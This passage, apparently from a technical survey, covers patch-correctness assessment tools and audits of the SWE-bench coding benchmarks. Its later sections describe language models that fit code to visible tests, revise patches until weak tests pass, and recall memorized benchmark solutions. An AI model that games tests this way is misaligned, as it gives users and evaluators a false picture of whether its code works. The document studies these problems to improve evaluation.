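Training a model avoids having to define a suspicious patch by hand. But the model can learn patterns in its training data that may not hold for other repair tools or projects. This is a form of overfitting, so a fair test needs patches from a different source.

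### The same tools on patches from PraPR

The repair tool PraPR produces many passing patches because it edits compiled Java code directly, which is fast enough to test every patch in its search space instead of stopping at the first one that passes. Only 4% of its 1,988 passing patches were correct. The largest previous hand-labeled collection had 902 patches from 21 tools, and 27% were correct.

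Yang and colleagues reran existing assessment tools on the PraPR patches. The table uses only PraPR patches for the older version of Defects4J, so that both sets come from the same benchmark. The older results cover the 902 patches or the subset a tool supported. For the BERT classifier, however, they come from its original test on 139 patches.

| Tool | Older patches: wrong ones rejected | Older patches: correct ones kept | PraPR: wrong ones rejected | PraPR: correct ones kept |
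|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-patterns | 33% | 85% | 174 of 1,264 (14%) | 37 of 47 (79%) |
| BERT classifier | 78% | 53% | 822 of 1,049 (78%) | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| ODS | 95% | 73% | 1,034 of 1,263 (82%) | 14 of 46 (30%) |
| PATCH-SIM | 39% | 78% | 210 of 493 (43%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Opad with EvoSuite | 14% | 100% | 148 of 1,264 (12%) | 47 of 47 (100%) |

ODS's performance dropped the most on PraPR's patches. PraPR often replaces one method call with another that returns the same type of value, which leaves most of the 202 features that ODS uses unchanged. For one charting bug, ODS accepted 23 of PraPR's 103 patches, but only two were correct. ODS also rejected more than 40% of the developers' fixes.

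The BERT classifier performed well on the older version of Defects4J, which supplied its training patches. On bugs found only in the newer version, it rejected 66% of the wrong patches and kept 53% of the correct ones, which is only slightly better than random guessing.

The low share of correct patches also means that most of the patches a tool accepts can be wrong. Of the patches ODS accepted, 84% were correct on the older collection, but only 6% (14 of 243) were correct on the PraPR patches in the table. The BERT classifier kept a larger share of the correct patches but still accepted more than eight wrong patches for each correct one.

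Similarity to the original code no longer helped rank patches in the full PraPR collection. Three similarity measures placed the first correct patch between sixth and seventh on average, among nearly ten patches per bug. A random order would have placed it around fifth, or earlier if a bug had several correct patches. The naturalness score did somewhat better, placing it about fourth.

PATCH-SIM's result is based on only ten correct patches, but one of its mistakes shows why the method can fail. It rejected the correct patch for the Commons Math bug where a product of zero wrongly caused an exception. Some existing tests had been passing with that exception, and PATCH-SIM rejected the patch because those tests ran very differently once the exception was gone.

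PATCH-SIM rejected 65 of 175 developer patches (37%) in this study, a much worse result than in the original one. The difference may come from the generated tests. A single passing test with a large change is enough to reject a patch, so a larger set of tests is more likely to reject a correct one.

Rejecting correct patches can cancel out the benefit of a filter. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment that counted how often the top-ranked patch was correct across ten repair tools. The count was 176 without a filter. PATCH-SIM removed many wrong patches but lowered the count to 127, while a newer filter called PRISM raised it to 185.

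### Is a tool better than reading patches at random?

In 2024, Justyna Petke and colleagues proposed that an assessment tool should at least beat reading the passing patches in random order, which a developer can do without a tool. They ran ten repair tools on Defects4J under the same conditions. After three hours, the median number of different patches per tool and bug was only two, though the mean was 6.7.

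If N patches include K correct ones, the chance of finding at least one correct patch in n random draws is

1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n patches from N. The fraction is the chance that every draw is wrong. With six patches, two of them correct, there are C(6, 2) = 15 ways to draw two patches, and C(4, 2) = 6 of them contain only wrong ones. The chance of success is therefore 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. With three draws it is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

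| Patches read | Chance of having found a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 100% |

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) used this standard to test six assessment tools. The researchers wanted the mix of correct and wrong patches that a developer would see, so they avoided collections that combine different experiments or add developer fixes. One of their sets has 819 patches, 129 of them correct, which ten traditional tools produced for 92 bugs in up to eight hours. The other has 170 patches, 63 of them correct, which RepairLLaMA, a system based on a language model, produced for 50 bugs.

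The researchers selected two tools of each kind. The static tools were MIPI, which looks for suspicious patterns, and a naturalness tool. The dynamic tools were Invalidator and FIXCHECK, and the learned tools were Tian's classifier and LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model. MIPI failed to process more than half of the patches from traditional repair tools, so they left it out of the main comparison.

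For each of the 45 bugs in the larger set with at least one correct patch, they calculated how many patches a developer would have to read. After a tool has filtered the patches, this is the number of wrong patches it accepted, plus one. For random selection, it is the number of draws needed for an 85% or 95% chance of finding a correct patch, which would be four or five in the six-patch example.

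| Method | Bugs where random selection at 95% did as well or better | Mean patches to read, traditional tools | Mean patches to read, RepairLLaMA | Seconds per patch, traditional tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness tool | 32 of 45 (71%) | 8.5 | 3.1 | 7 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 34 of 45 (76%) | 10.4 | 3.1 | 8 |
| Invalidator | 37 of 45 (82%) | 8.6 | 2.9 | 186 |
| Tian's classifier | 38 of 45 (84%) | 11.3 | 3.1 | 1 |
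| FIXCHECK | 43 of 45 (96%) | 11.3 | 3.0 | 70 |
| Random selection at 95% | – | 9.0 | 2.9 | – |
| Random selection at 85% | – | 7.4 | 2.7 | – |

Tian's classifier rejected every correct patch for 29 of the 45 bugs, and LLM4PatchCorrect did so for 21. For those bugs, the means count all of the patches. Invalidator instead accepted many wrong patches. It kept 92% of the correct patches but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones, while LLM4PatchCorrect kept 45% of the correct patches and rejected 87% of the wrong ones.

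The results were similar when Williams and colleagues used only patches from the first hour of repair. Random selection did as well or better on 64% to 97% of bugs, depending on the tool.

LLM4PatchCorrect had the highest accuracy on the traditional tools' patches, at 80%. But 84% of those patches were wrong, so a rule that rejected every patch would have been more accurate without identifying any correct ones. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, LLM4PatchCorrect, Invalidator and FIXCHECK all did better than chance on these patches, but none did on the RepairLLaMA patches.

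### How strong is the case for random selection?

The figures of 71% to 96% overstate how badly the tools did, because they include ties as wins for random selection. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so one random draw always succeeded and no tool could beat it. Of the other 29 bugs, the naturalness tool needed fewer patches than random selection at 95% for 13, the same number for seven, and more for nine, including five where it rejected every correct patch.

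The count for an assessment tool also guarantees a correct patch if the tool kept one, while the count for random selection needs only a 95% or 85% chance of finding one. In the example, a tool that accepted all six patches would have a count of five, compared with four for random selection at 85%, even though the developer would be reading the same patches.

More seriously, the comparison leaves out 47 of the 92 bugs because they had no correct patch. For those bugs, a developer reading in random order would check every patch without finding a correct one. A tool that rejected all of those patches would save that work, so a tool like LLM4PatchCorrect could be more useful than its count suggests.

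Ranking patches helps little when a bug has only a few plausible ones. If one of three patches is correct, even the worst ranking puts it in the top three. *Ranking Plausible Patches by Historic Feature Frequencies* (2024) therefore excludes bugs with fewer than four plausible patches.

Random selection works much worse on large pools of patches. That study's 23,032 patches cover only 168 bugs, and one repair tool produced 199 patches per bug. In the data of Williams and colleagues, one bug had a single correct patch among 54. Most developers surveyed for *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) wanted to review no more than five patches, and five chosen at random from those 54 would include the correct one only 9% of the time. The naturalness tool reduced the number of patches to 27, still far more than five.

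An assessment tool is therefore most likely to help with large pools of patches. Using the tool to reorder patches instead of discarding any could also help, because a developer could still reach a correct patch that the tool had ranked low.

### The learned methods of 2026

Newer classifiers have much higher reported accuracy. *ComPass* is meant to teach a model that code can look different and still do the same thing. It rewrites code with 18 rules, such as renaming a variable or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. BERT then learns to give versions of the same code similar vectors, using about 485,000 pieces of unlabeled code and 1.2 million rewritten versions. Finally, the model is trained on labeled patches and rewritten copies of them. ComPass reaches 88.35% accuracy on 2,274 patches.

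Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness*, compared ways of presenting code to a classifier and trained more than 500 models. The best combination of each type had the following accuracy:

| How the classifier sees the code | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 80.41% |
| A sequence of tokens | 82.48% |
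| A syntax tree | 82.94% |
| A graph that also shows the order of execution and the flow of data | 83.73% |

The graph representation performed best, but it beat the syntax tree by less than one percentage point. Combining two types of representation often helped, but adding a third could reduce performance.

These tests don't answer the objection that Williams and colleagues raised. Both studies used 2,274 patches from more than 30 repair tools, not patches produced under the same conditions. *CL4SE* (2026) describes a collection of the same size, probably the same one, with 1,105 correct patches and 1,169 overfitted ones, including developer fixes added to balance the two groups. Nearly half of those patches are correct, compared with 16% of the traditional tools' patches in the test by Williams and colleagues, and 4% of PraPR's.

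This difference matters even if a classifier is equally good at judging both kinds of patch everywhere. Suppose it keeps 88% of correct patches and rejects 88% of wrong ones:

| Collection | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced collection | 1,105 | 1,169 | 87% |
| Ten traditional tools | 129 | 690 | 58% |
| PraPR | 83 | 1,905 | 24% |

A tool this good would still be useful, since it would raise the share of correct patches from 4% to 24% on the PraPR collection. But earlier classifiers got worse on new patches. Tian's classifier kept only 27% of the correct patches in the test by Williams and colleagues. ComPass also outperformed its rivals on projects left out of its training. This encouraging result shows that it can handle new projects, but not that it can handle a realistic mix of patches or save a developer time compared with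 random selection.

Language models can also judge patches directly. The main example with a realistic test is LLM4PatchCorrect, but it uses StarCoder-7B, a far weaker model than the best of late 2026. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

Better repair systems also change what an assessment tool needs to do. *PracRepair* (2026), using GPT-4o and given the exact location of each fault, produced a plausible patch for 413 Defects4J bugs and a correct one for 333 of them (81%). In the larger set that Williams and colleagues used, 45 of 92 bugs (49%) had a correct patch. When most repairable bugs have a correct patch among a few candidates, a filter that discards half of the correct patches does more harm than good. But for the other 80 bugs in the PracRepair results, a developer needs a tool that can identify every patch as wrong.

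## Audits of benchmarks for language-model repair

The best-known scores for program repair by language models come from SWE-bench, a benchmark that counts a patch as a success if it passes tests written by the project's own programmers. Since 2025, several groups have looked for faulty patches among those that passed, by running further tests and reading samples by hand. Other audits looked for tests that reject working patches.

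### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took their tasks from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in "issues". A programmer can then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, which often includes new tests. The researchers selected tasks in three steps:

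1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files.
3. They ran the new tests with and without the rest of the pull request, and kept it only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it.

This left 2,294 tasks. In each, a model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average) and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs "fail-to-pass" tests, which check whether the problem is gone, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which check whether other features still work. These correspond to GenProg's negative and positive tests, respectively. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but about 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

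Unlike GenProg, the model has no access to the tests used to evaluate its patch, so it can't special-case their inputs or try thousands of edits until one passes. Models that do have access sometimes fit their code to the tests. But hiding a test doesn't make it stricter, and a wrong patch can still pass because the programmer wrote the test to check one particular fix.

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 from the rest.

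The developers were mainly asked whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could report tests that were too easy to pass, but only in a free-text comment. Verified tasks have therefore passed a check for fairness, but not a systematic check that wrong patches fail.

### A patch that fixes escape() but not urlize()

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) gives an example from Verified. Django, a framework for building websites, has a function called `escape()` that replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes. The task django-11276 is to change the format of these codes, so that an apostrophe, for instance, becomes `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Browsers show both as an apostrophe, but `urlize()`, a function that turns web addresses in a text into links, has to convert the codes back first and is written for the old format.

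| | Original code | Developers' fix | Trae's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `escape()` produces | old code | new code | new code |
| `urlize()` expects | old code | new code | old code |
| Test of `escape()` | fails | passes | passes |
| Link to an address with an apostrophe | right | right | wrong |

Trae, a coding agent, made the change to `escape()` described in the issue but did not change `urlize()`. Its patch passed the developers' test, which checks only the output of `escape()`. The developers' fix also passes a test that sends an address through both functions and checks the final link, but Trae's patch fails it.

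GenProg often removed a feature because that was the quickest way to pass the tests. Trae had no access to the test, so its mistake didn't come from searching for a shortcut to pass it. Human programmers make the same kind of mistake, and the test was too narrow to catch it.

### When a difference is an error

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches, written by three coding agents, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers first ran the project's other test files. They ignored failures that concerned only code style and excluded tests that gave unstable results with the developers' fix.

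They then applied their own differential testing tool, PatchDiff. It selects functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and prompts it for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

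| Agent | Patches that passed | Failed the wider developer tests | Behaved differently from the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |
| Total | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

The 68 patches that failed the projects' own tests are the clearest errors. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the result no longer worked with Django's existing decoding function. SWE-bench could have caught these patches by running test files it already had.

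Behaving differently from the developers' fix is weaker evidence that a patch is wrong, because two correct programs can differ where the required behavior is unspecified. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 suspicious patches, along with the issues and the test results, and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 unclear.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Under a certain setting, SymPy failed to create a point with real coordinates because a check wrongly identified them as imaginary. The patch turned off the check under that setting, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. GenProg had handled libtiff's faulty overflow check in much the same way.

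In a typical unclear case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users saved certain figures to disk. The agent's patch stopped the crash, but a figure loaded from disk no longer had its "canvas", the object that draws it. The developers' fix kept the canvas available. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so neither the agent nor the researchers could determine whether the canvas mattered.

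Of the four patches judged correct, two differed from the developers' fix only because that fix also included changes unrelated to the issue. The other two differed only on inputs the program was never meant to handle.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. They assume that the 77 are typical of the 260, and they add 23 patches that failed the wider developer tests but PatchDiff had not flagged. The estimate counts every unclear patch as right, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two, and faults that neither method detected would raise it.

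Later work sometimes treats discrepancies as errors. Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of passing patches that are incorrect, although Wang and colleagues had confirmed errors in only 22 of the 77 patches they read.

Li and colleagues apply the word "overfitting" to any wrong patch that passes the tests, while Wang and colleagues reserve it for tools that have access to the tests. Plausible but incorrect patches like Trae's count as overfitted in the broader sense, even though no search fitted them to the tests.

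### Adding tests to the benchmark

Other researchers tried to strengthen the benchmark's tests so that wrong patches would fail them. Their tools all use the developers' fix as the oracle, so any new test has to pass with that fix.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to find where new tests belonged in a project's test files and then to write them. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where an agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results. They found 26 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks.

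Of the patches that had passed, 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong on the 26 Verified tasks, and 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong on the 23 Lite tasks. These percentages cover only tasks whose tests were already known to be weak, so they are a poor guide to how often passing patches are wrong in general. Two of UTBoost's developers and several new colleagues later ran its tests on 11,041 passing patches from across Verified, and 105 failed, or about 1%.

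One task required a function in the charting library Seaborn to fit a curve even if some x or y values are missing. The original test had missing values in both x and y. A patch by an IBM agent dropped the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

UTBoost also reports a fault in SWE-bench's test harness, which searches the tests' printed output to find which ones passed. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description, followed by "ok", on the next. In those cases, the harness recorded the description as the test's name.

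Faults of this kind affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and 164 of the 300 Lite tasks. With a corrected harness, 79 patches recorded as passing in Verified and 64 in Lite turned out to have failed. As with GenProg's PHP experiments, adding tests would not have solved the problem, because the harness misread the results of tests it already ran.

### Tests built from deliberately wrong patches

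A more aggressive tool appeared in 2026. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests don't run:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests.
2. It rewrites any test that seems to depend on details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
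3. The tool traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them.
4. If no test runs some of those lines, GPT-5 writes tests that do.

The second stage looks for mistakes that the tests run but don't notice:

1. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the developers' fix that contain subtle errors but still pass the original tests.
2. Three language models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently.
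3. If a wrong version passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it.
4. If a version that behaves the same fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), including at least one in 251 of the 500 tasks. The extra tests requested from GPT-5 accounted for most of these tasks (190). Testing the unexecuted lines raised the count to 198, and using the deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251. Better coverage had also made little difference in the experiments on Java repair.

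Some of these rejections are debatable, as one Django task shows. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts it only as text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. All 25 passed the original test, which used a text password. SWE-ABS added a test with a password that wasn't text, such as a number, and rejected them. The developers' version is safer, but the task was to reorganize the code, so a reader could reasonably count these patches among the unclear ones.

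The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They classed 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes, and most of the rest as mistakes about data types or limits. They had no category for patches that might be acceptable, whereas Wang and colleagues couldn't decide about two thirds of the patches they read. Some of the 2,184 rejections probably concern behavior that the issue didn't specify.

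Li and colleagues built a similar tool, PROBE, which alters the developers' fix with 32 kinds of small edit, such as replacing "equal" with "not equal", and also asks GPT-5 mini for plausible but wrong versions. In 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed every original test.

The 77% figure measures how much room the tests leave for mistakes, not how often agents get the tasks wrong. GPT-5 mini could read the tests and was told to write versions that were likely to pass, and some versions may have been harmless despite the filters.

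Li and colleagues examined a sample of 77 tasks to see why the altered versions passed. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, they didn't run all the paths the fix changed, and in 13 they checked the result too loosely. In the other six, the mistake showed up only in environments the tests didn't recreate, such as a system with a password already stored on it.

One of the loose checks tested Django code that splits a long list into pages. The code should return "Page" objects, but the test converted the result to a plain list and checked only its contents, so it accepted versions that returned raw data. GenProg's empty list passed a similarly loose check, which tested only whether the output was sorted.

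PROBE produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. The tests rejected 329 (8.5%) of about 3,850 passing patches from ten leading agents. Two further runs of the whole procedure rejected 353 and 312 patches, so the result doesn't depend much on chance. The researchers read 66 of the rejected patches and judged them invalid, although the paper also mentions one ambiguous case.

### The same agents under different tests

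SWE-ABS and PROBE both tested the following five agents. The table gives the percentage of Verified tasks that each agent solved.

| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
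| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

Every score falls, but SWE-ABS lowers the scores about twice as much as PROBE does. The ranking also changes, with Trae first in this group under PROBE's tests and third under SWE-ABS's.

These results leave little doubt that wrong patches that passed the tests inflated the original scores, but they don't establish by how much. PROBE may miss many wrong patches, SWE-ABS may reject many acceptable ones, or both may be true. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost with GPT-5 mini on the patches from their ten agents. It rejected 129, but only 14 of these were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. With so little overlap, each tool must be missing many wrong patches, unless a large share of the rejections are mistakes.

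Independent judges, like the 35 professional developers who labeled Java patches in 2019, could help settle this. The researchers who built PatchDiff, UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PROBE also judged the patches in their studies. Even a patch confirmed as correct might not satisfy a project's maintainers, who also care about how the code is written.

### Tests that reject valid patches

A test can also reject a correct patch. Someone who writes a test after the fix can easily check for a detail that only that fix has, and new tests based on the developers' fix have the same weakness.

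SWE-ABS rewrote tests that seemed too specific and loosened those that rejected an equivalent version. The researchers then inspected the results for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the added tests still required something particular to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without those 53 tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2% of the passing patches.

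The researchers describe 53 out of 500 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Because this is a share of tasks rather than of valid patches, it doesn't measure how many valid patches the uncorrected tests rejected. PROBE discarded 302 of its 1,316 candidate tests (23%) because they could reject valid patches. It found some of them by rewriting the developers' fix without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables, and checking which tests then failed.

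For 61.1% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2024 screening of the original benchmark, at least one of the three developers reviewing the task reported that its tests might reject valid solutions. One task was to fix a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that ignored one of its settings. The test required a warning whose exact wording the programmers had agreed on after the issue was written, in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

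Removing such tasks raised the scores. With the best available setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that unfair tasks had lowered the earlier scores.

Some flawed tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified after the screening. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

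| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | A test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| The tests check features that the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | The original fix resolved three issues, but the model sees only one of them |
| Other problems | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified's 500. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were fair, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group, described Verified's error rate as relatively low in its own review.

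Weak tests raise a model's score when a wrong patch passes, and overly strict tests lower it when a valid patch fails. If a model gained ten tasks from weak tests and lost ten to overly strict ones, its score would be correct, but 20 tasks would be misclassified. The audits also sampled differently, with PatchDiff, UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PROBE judging patches that had passed and OpenAI examining tasks that a model often failed.

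### Memorized solutions

OpenAI's second reason for dropping Verified was that its tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the developers' fix during training. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled both the fix and exact details of the problem for one Django task when given only the task's ID.

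OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so its test doesn't show how much of any score came from memory. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for the same problem by comparing models' results on issues from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, but all of them solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

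*Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats memorization and overfitting as separate problems that need separate evidence. A memorized patch can be correct, but it makes the model look more capable than it is. Overfitting happens when weak tests accept a program that doesn't work, whether or not the model has seen the task before. Stronger tests can't detect a memorized fix, and new or private tasks can have tests that are just as weak as the old ones.

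The two problems can still affect each other. In another Django task, the tests require a new setting named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it had learned the setting from a later version of Django. Unfair tests therefore favor models trained on the answer. Adding tests might increase this advantage, since the developers' fix passes every new test by design.

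### Benchmarks in use at the end of 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer and span several programming languages. In eight months, the best models went from solving 23.3% of these tasks to solving 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

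This audit covered both kinds of error. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. The real share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. SWE-ABS also found weak tests in the benchmark. On a sample of 150 tasks, its new tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than on Verified, whose tasks are easier.

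Verified is still in use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version with 484 tasks that the group has validated on its own computers. This kind of check can remove tasks that don't run properly, but it doesn't strengthen weak tests.

The SWE-bench team released a different kind of benchmark, ProgramBench, in May 2026. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, as in the *SpecFirst* experiments. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, another AI agent wrote the tests, and each test had to meet three conditions:

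- An automated check approves its assertions.
- The original program passes it.
- A dummy program fails it.

The last condition resembles Weimer's question of whether the empty program can pass. It removes the weakest tests, but a test that rejects a dummy may still accept a program with a subtle fault.

ProgramBench largely avoids the problem of unclear patches. The task is to reproduce the original program's behavior, so any difference from the original is an error by definition. A test could still be unfair if it checks a detail that the agent had no reason to try. Vetto has released a set of 50 similar tasks, with extra checks for fairness, duplicated tests and ways to cheat.

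Some new benchmarks also test more than a single fix. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company where agents must gather requirements from 26 simulated colleagues. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Reporting only the share of tests passed would make these models look much closer to finishing the work.

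In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking of coding systems include an audit trail with the results of any audits, the requirements that the tests assume but the task doesn't mention, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Much of this material now exists for Verified, but the audits that produced it began only after companies had started using the scores to promote their models.

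## Language models that can see or run the tests

A model cannot see SWE-bench's tests until it has submitted its patch. In ordinary programming work, however, a model usually gets a project that already contains tests and can run them any number of times. The companies that build these models also use tests to score attempts during training. Once a test has influenced a patch, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct.

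### Four ways that tests reach a model

| How the tests come in | What they can influence | Are they still held-out evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The user includes them in the prompt | The code can fit the listed inputs | No |
| The model runs them and revises its code | Each result affects the next version | No |
| The model writes them itself | They can repeat the model's misreading of the task | No, if they help to revise or choose the patch. Otherwise only weakly |
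| The developer rewards passing them in training | The model's behavior on later tasks | No for the training tasks, but new tasks can have held-out tests |

Hiding the text of a test does not prevent overfitting if the model still learns whether its code passed, because it can keep changing the code until it passes, much as GenProg did. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* therefore treats a test as procedurally separate only if both its content and its results stay hidden until the system has chosen its final patch. Even a test that meets this condition can be weak, as the audits of SWE-bench found. Visible tests are still useful for catching later regressions.

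### Revising a patch until its test passes

People who report a bug seldom supply a test for it, so many repair systems have a model write one from the report. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the 449-task experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model revised its patches to pass such tests. The tasks came from *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024), a benchmark derived from SWE-bench for systems that write tests before a fix exists.

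A repair system called Agentless wrote a patch for each task, and a test generator called e-Otter++ wrote a test. Both used the same language model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. If the patch failed the test, a loop began:

1. The model read the test logs and picked either the code or the test to change.
2. It rewrote that part.
3. The system ran the test on the old and new code. It stopped if the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code.
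4. Otherwise, it kept the change only if a score improved. The score combined the two test results with the share of changed lines that the test ran.

The loop ran for at most 15 rounds. The researchers then checked the patches with hidden tests, which were the developers' own tests for the issue and for existing features.

| Model | Patches | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
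|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempts | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Added by the loop | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Total | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First attempts | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | Added by the loop | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| GPT-4o | Total | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The loop revised only patches that had failed the generated test, so the number of passing patches and the number of wrong ones both rose. It left the first 229 Claude patches unchanged and added 22 more, most of them wrong. The higher overall failure rate therefore doesn't mean that revision damaged patches that already passed. The added patches were also for tasks where the first patch had failed the generated test, and these tasks may have been harder to begin with.

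The loop helped Claude on 22 tasks according to the generated tests, but the net gain on the hidden tests was only five. Eight of the 22 revised patches passed the hidden tests, including one that had already passed before the revision. The loop also broke two other patches that had been working.

A repair loop can break a working patch when the generated test is wrong. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) introduced e-Otter++ and reports that 63.0% of the tests it generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the buggy program and passed with the developers' fix. The other 37% didn't expose the bug or rejected the developers' fix.

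A test can also be right but too narrow. In one Django task, a page displayed stored data in Python's notation, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, instead of JSON, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked only this example. The first patch failed, so the model wrote a new one that passed. It converted the data to JSON and showed an empty placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The developers' test included data that can't be converted to JSON. The page should display such data as it is, but the new patch replaced it with the placeholder.

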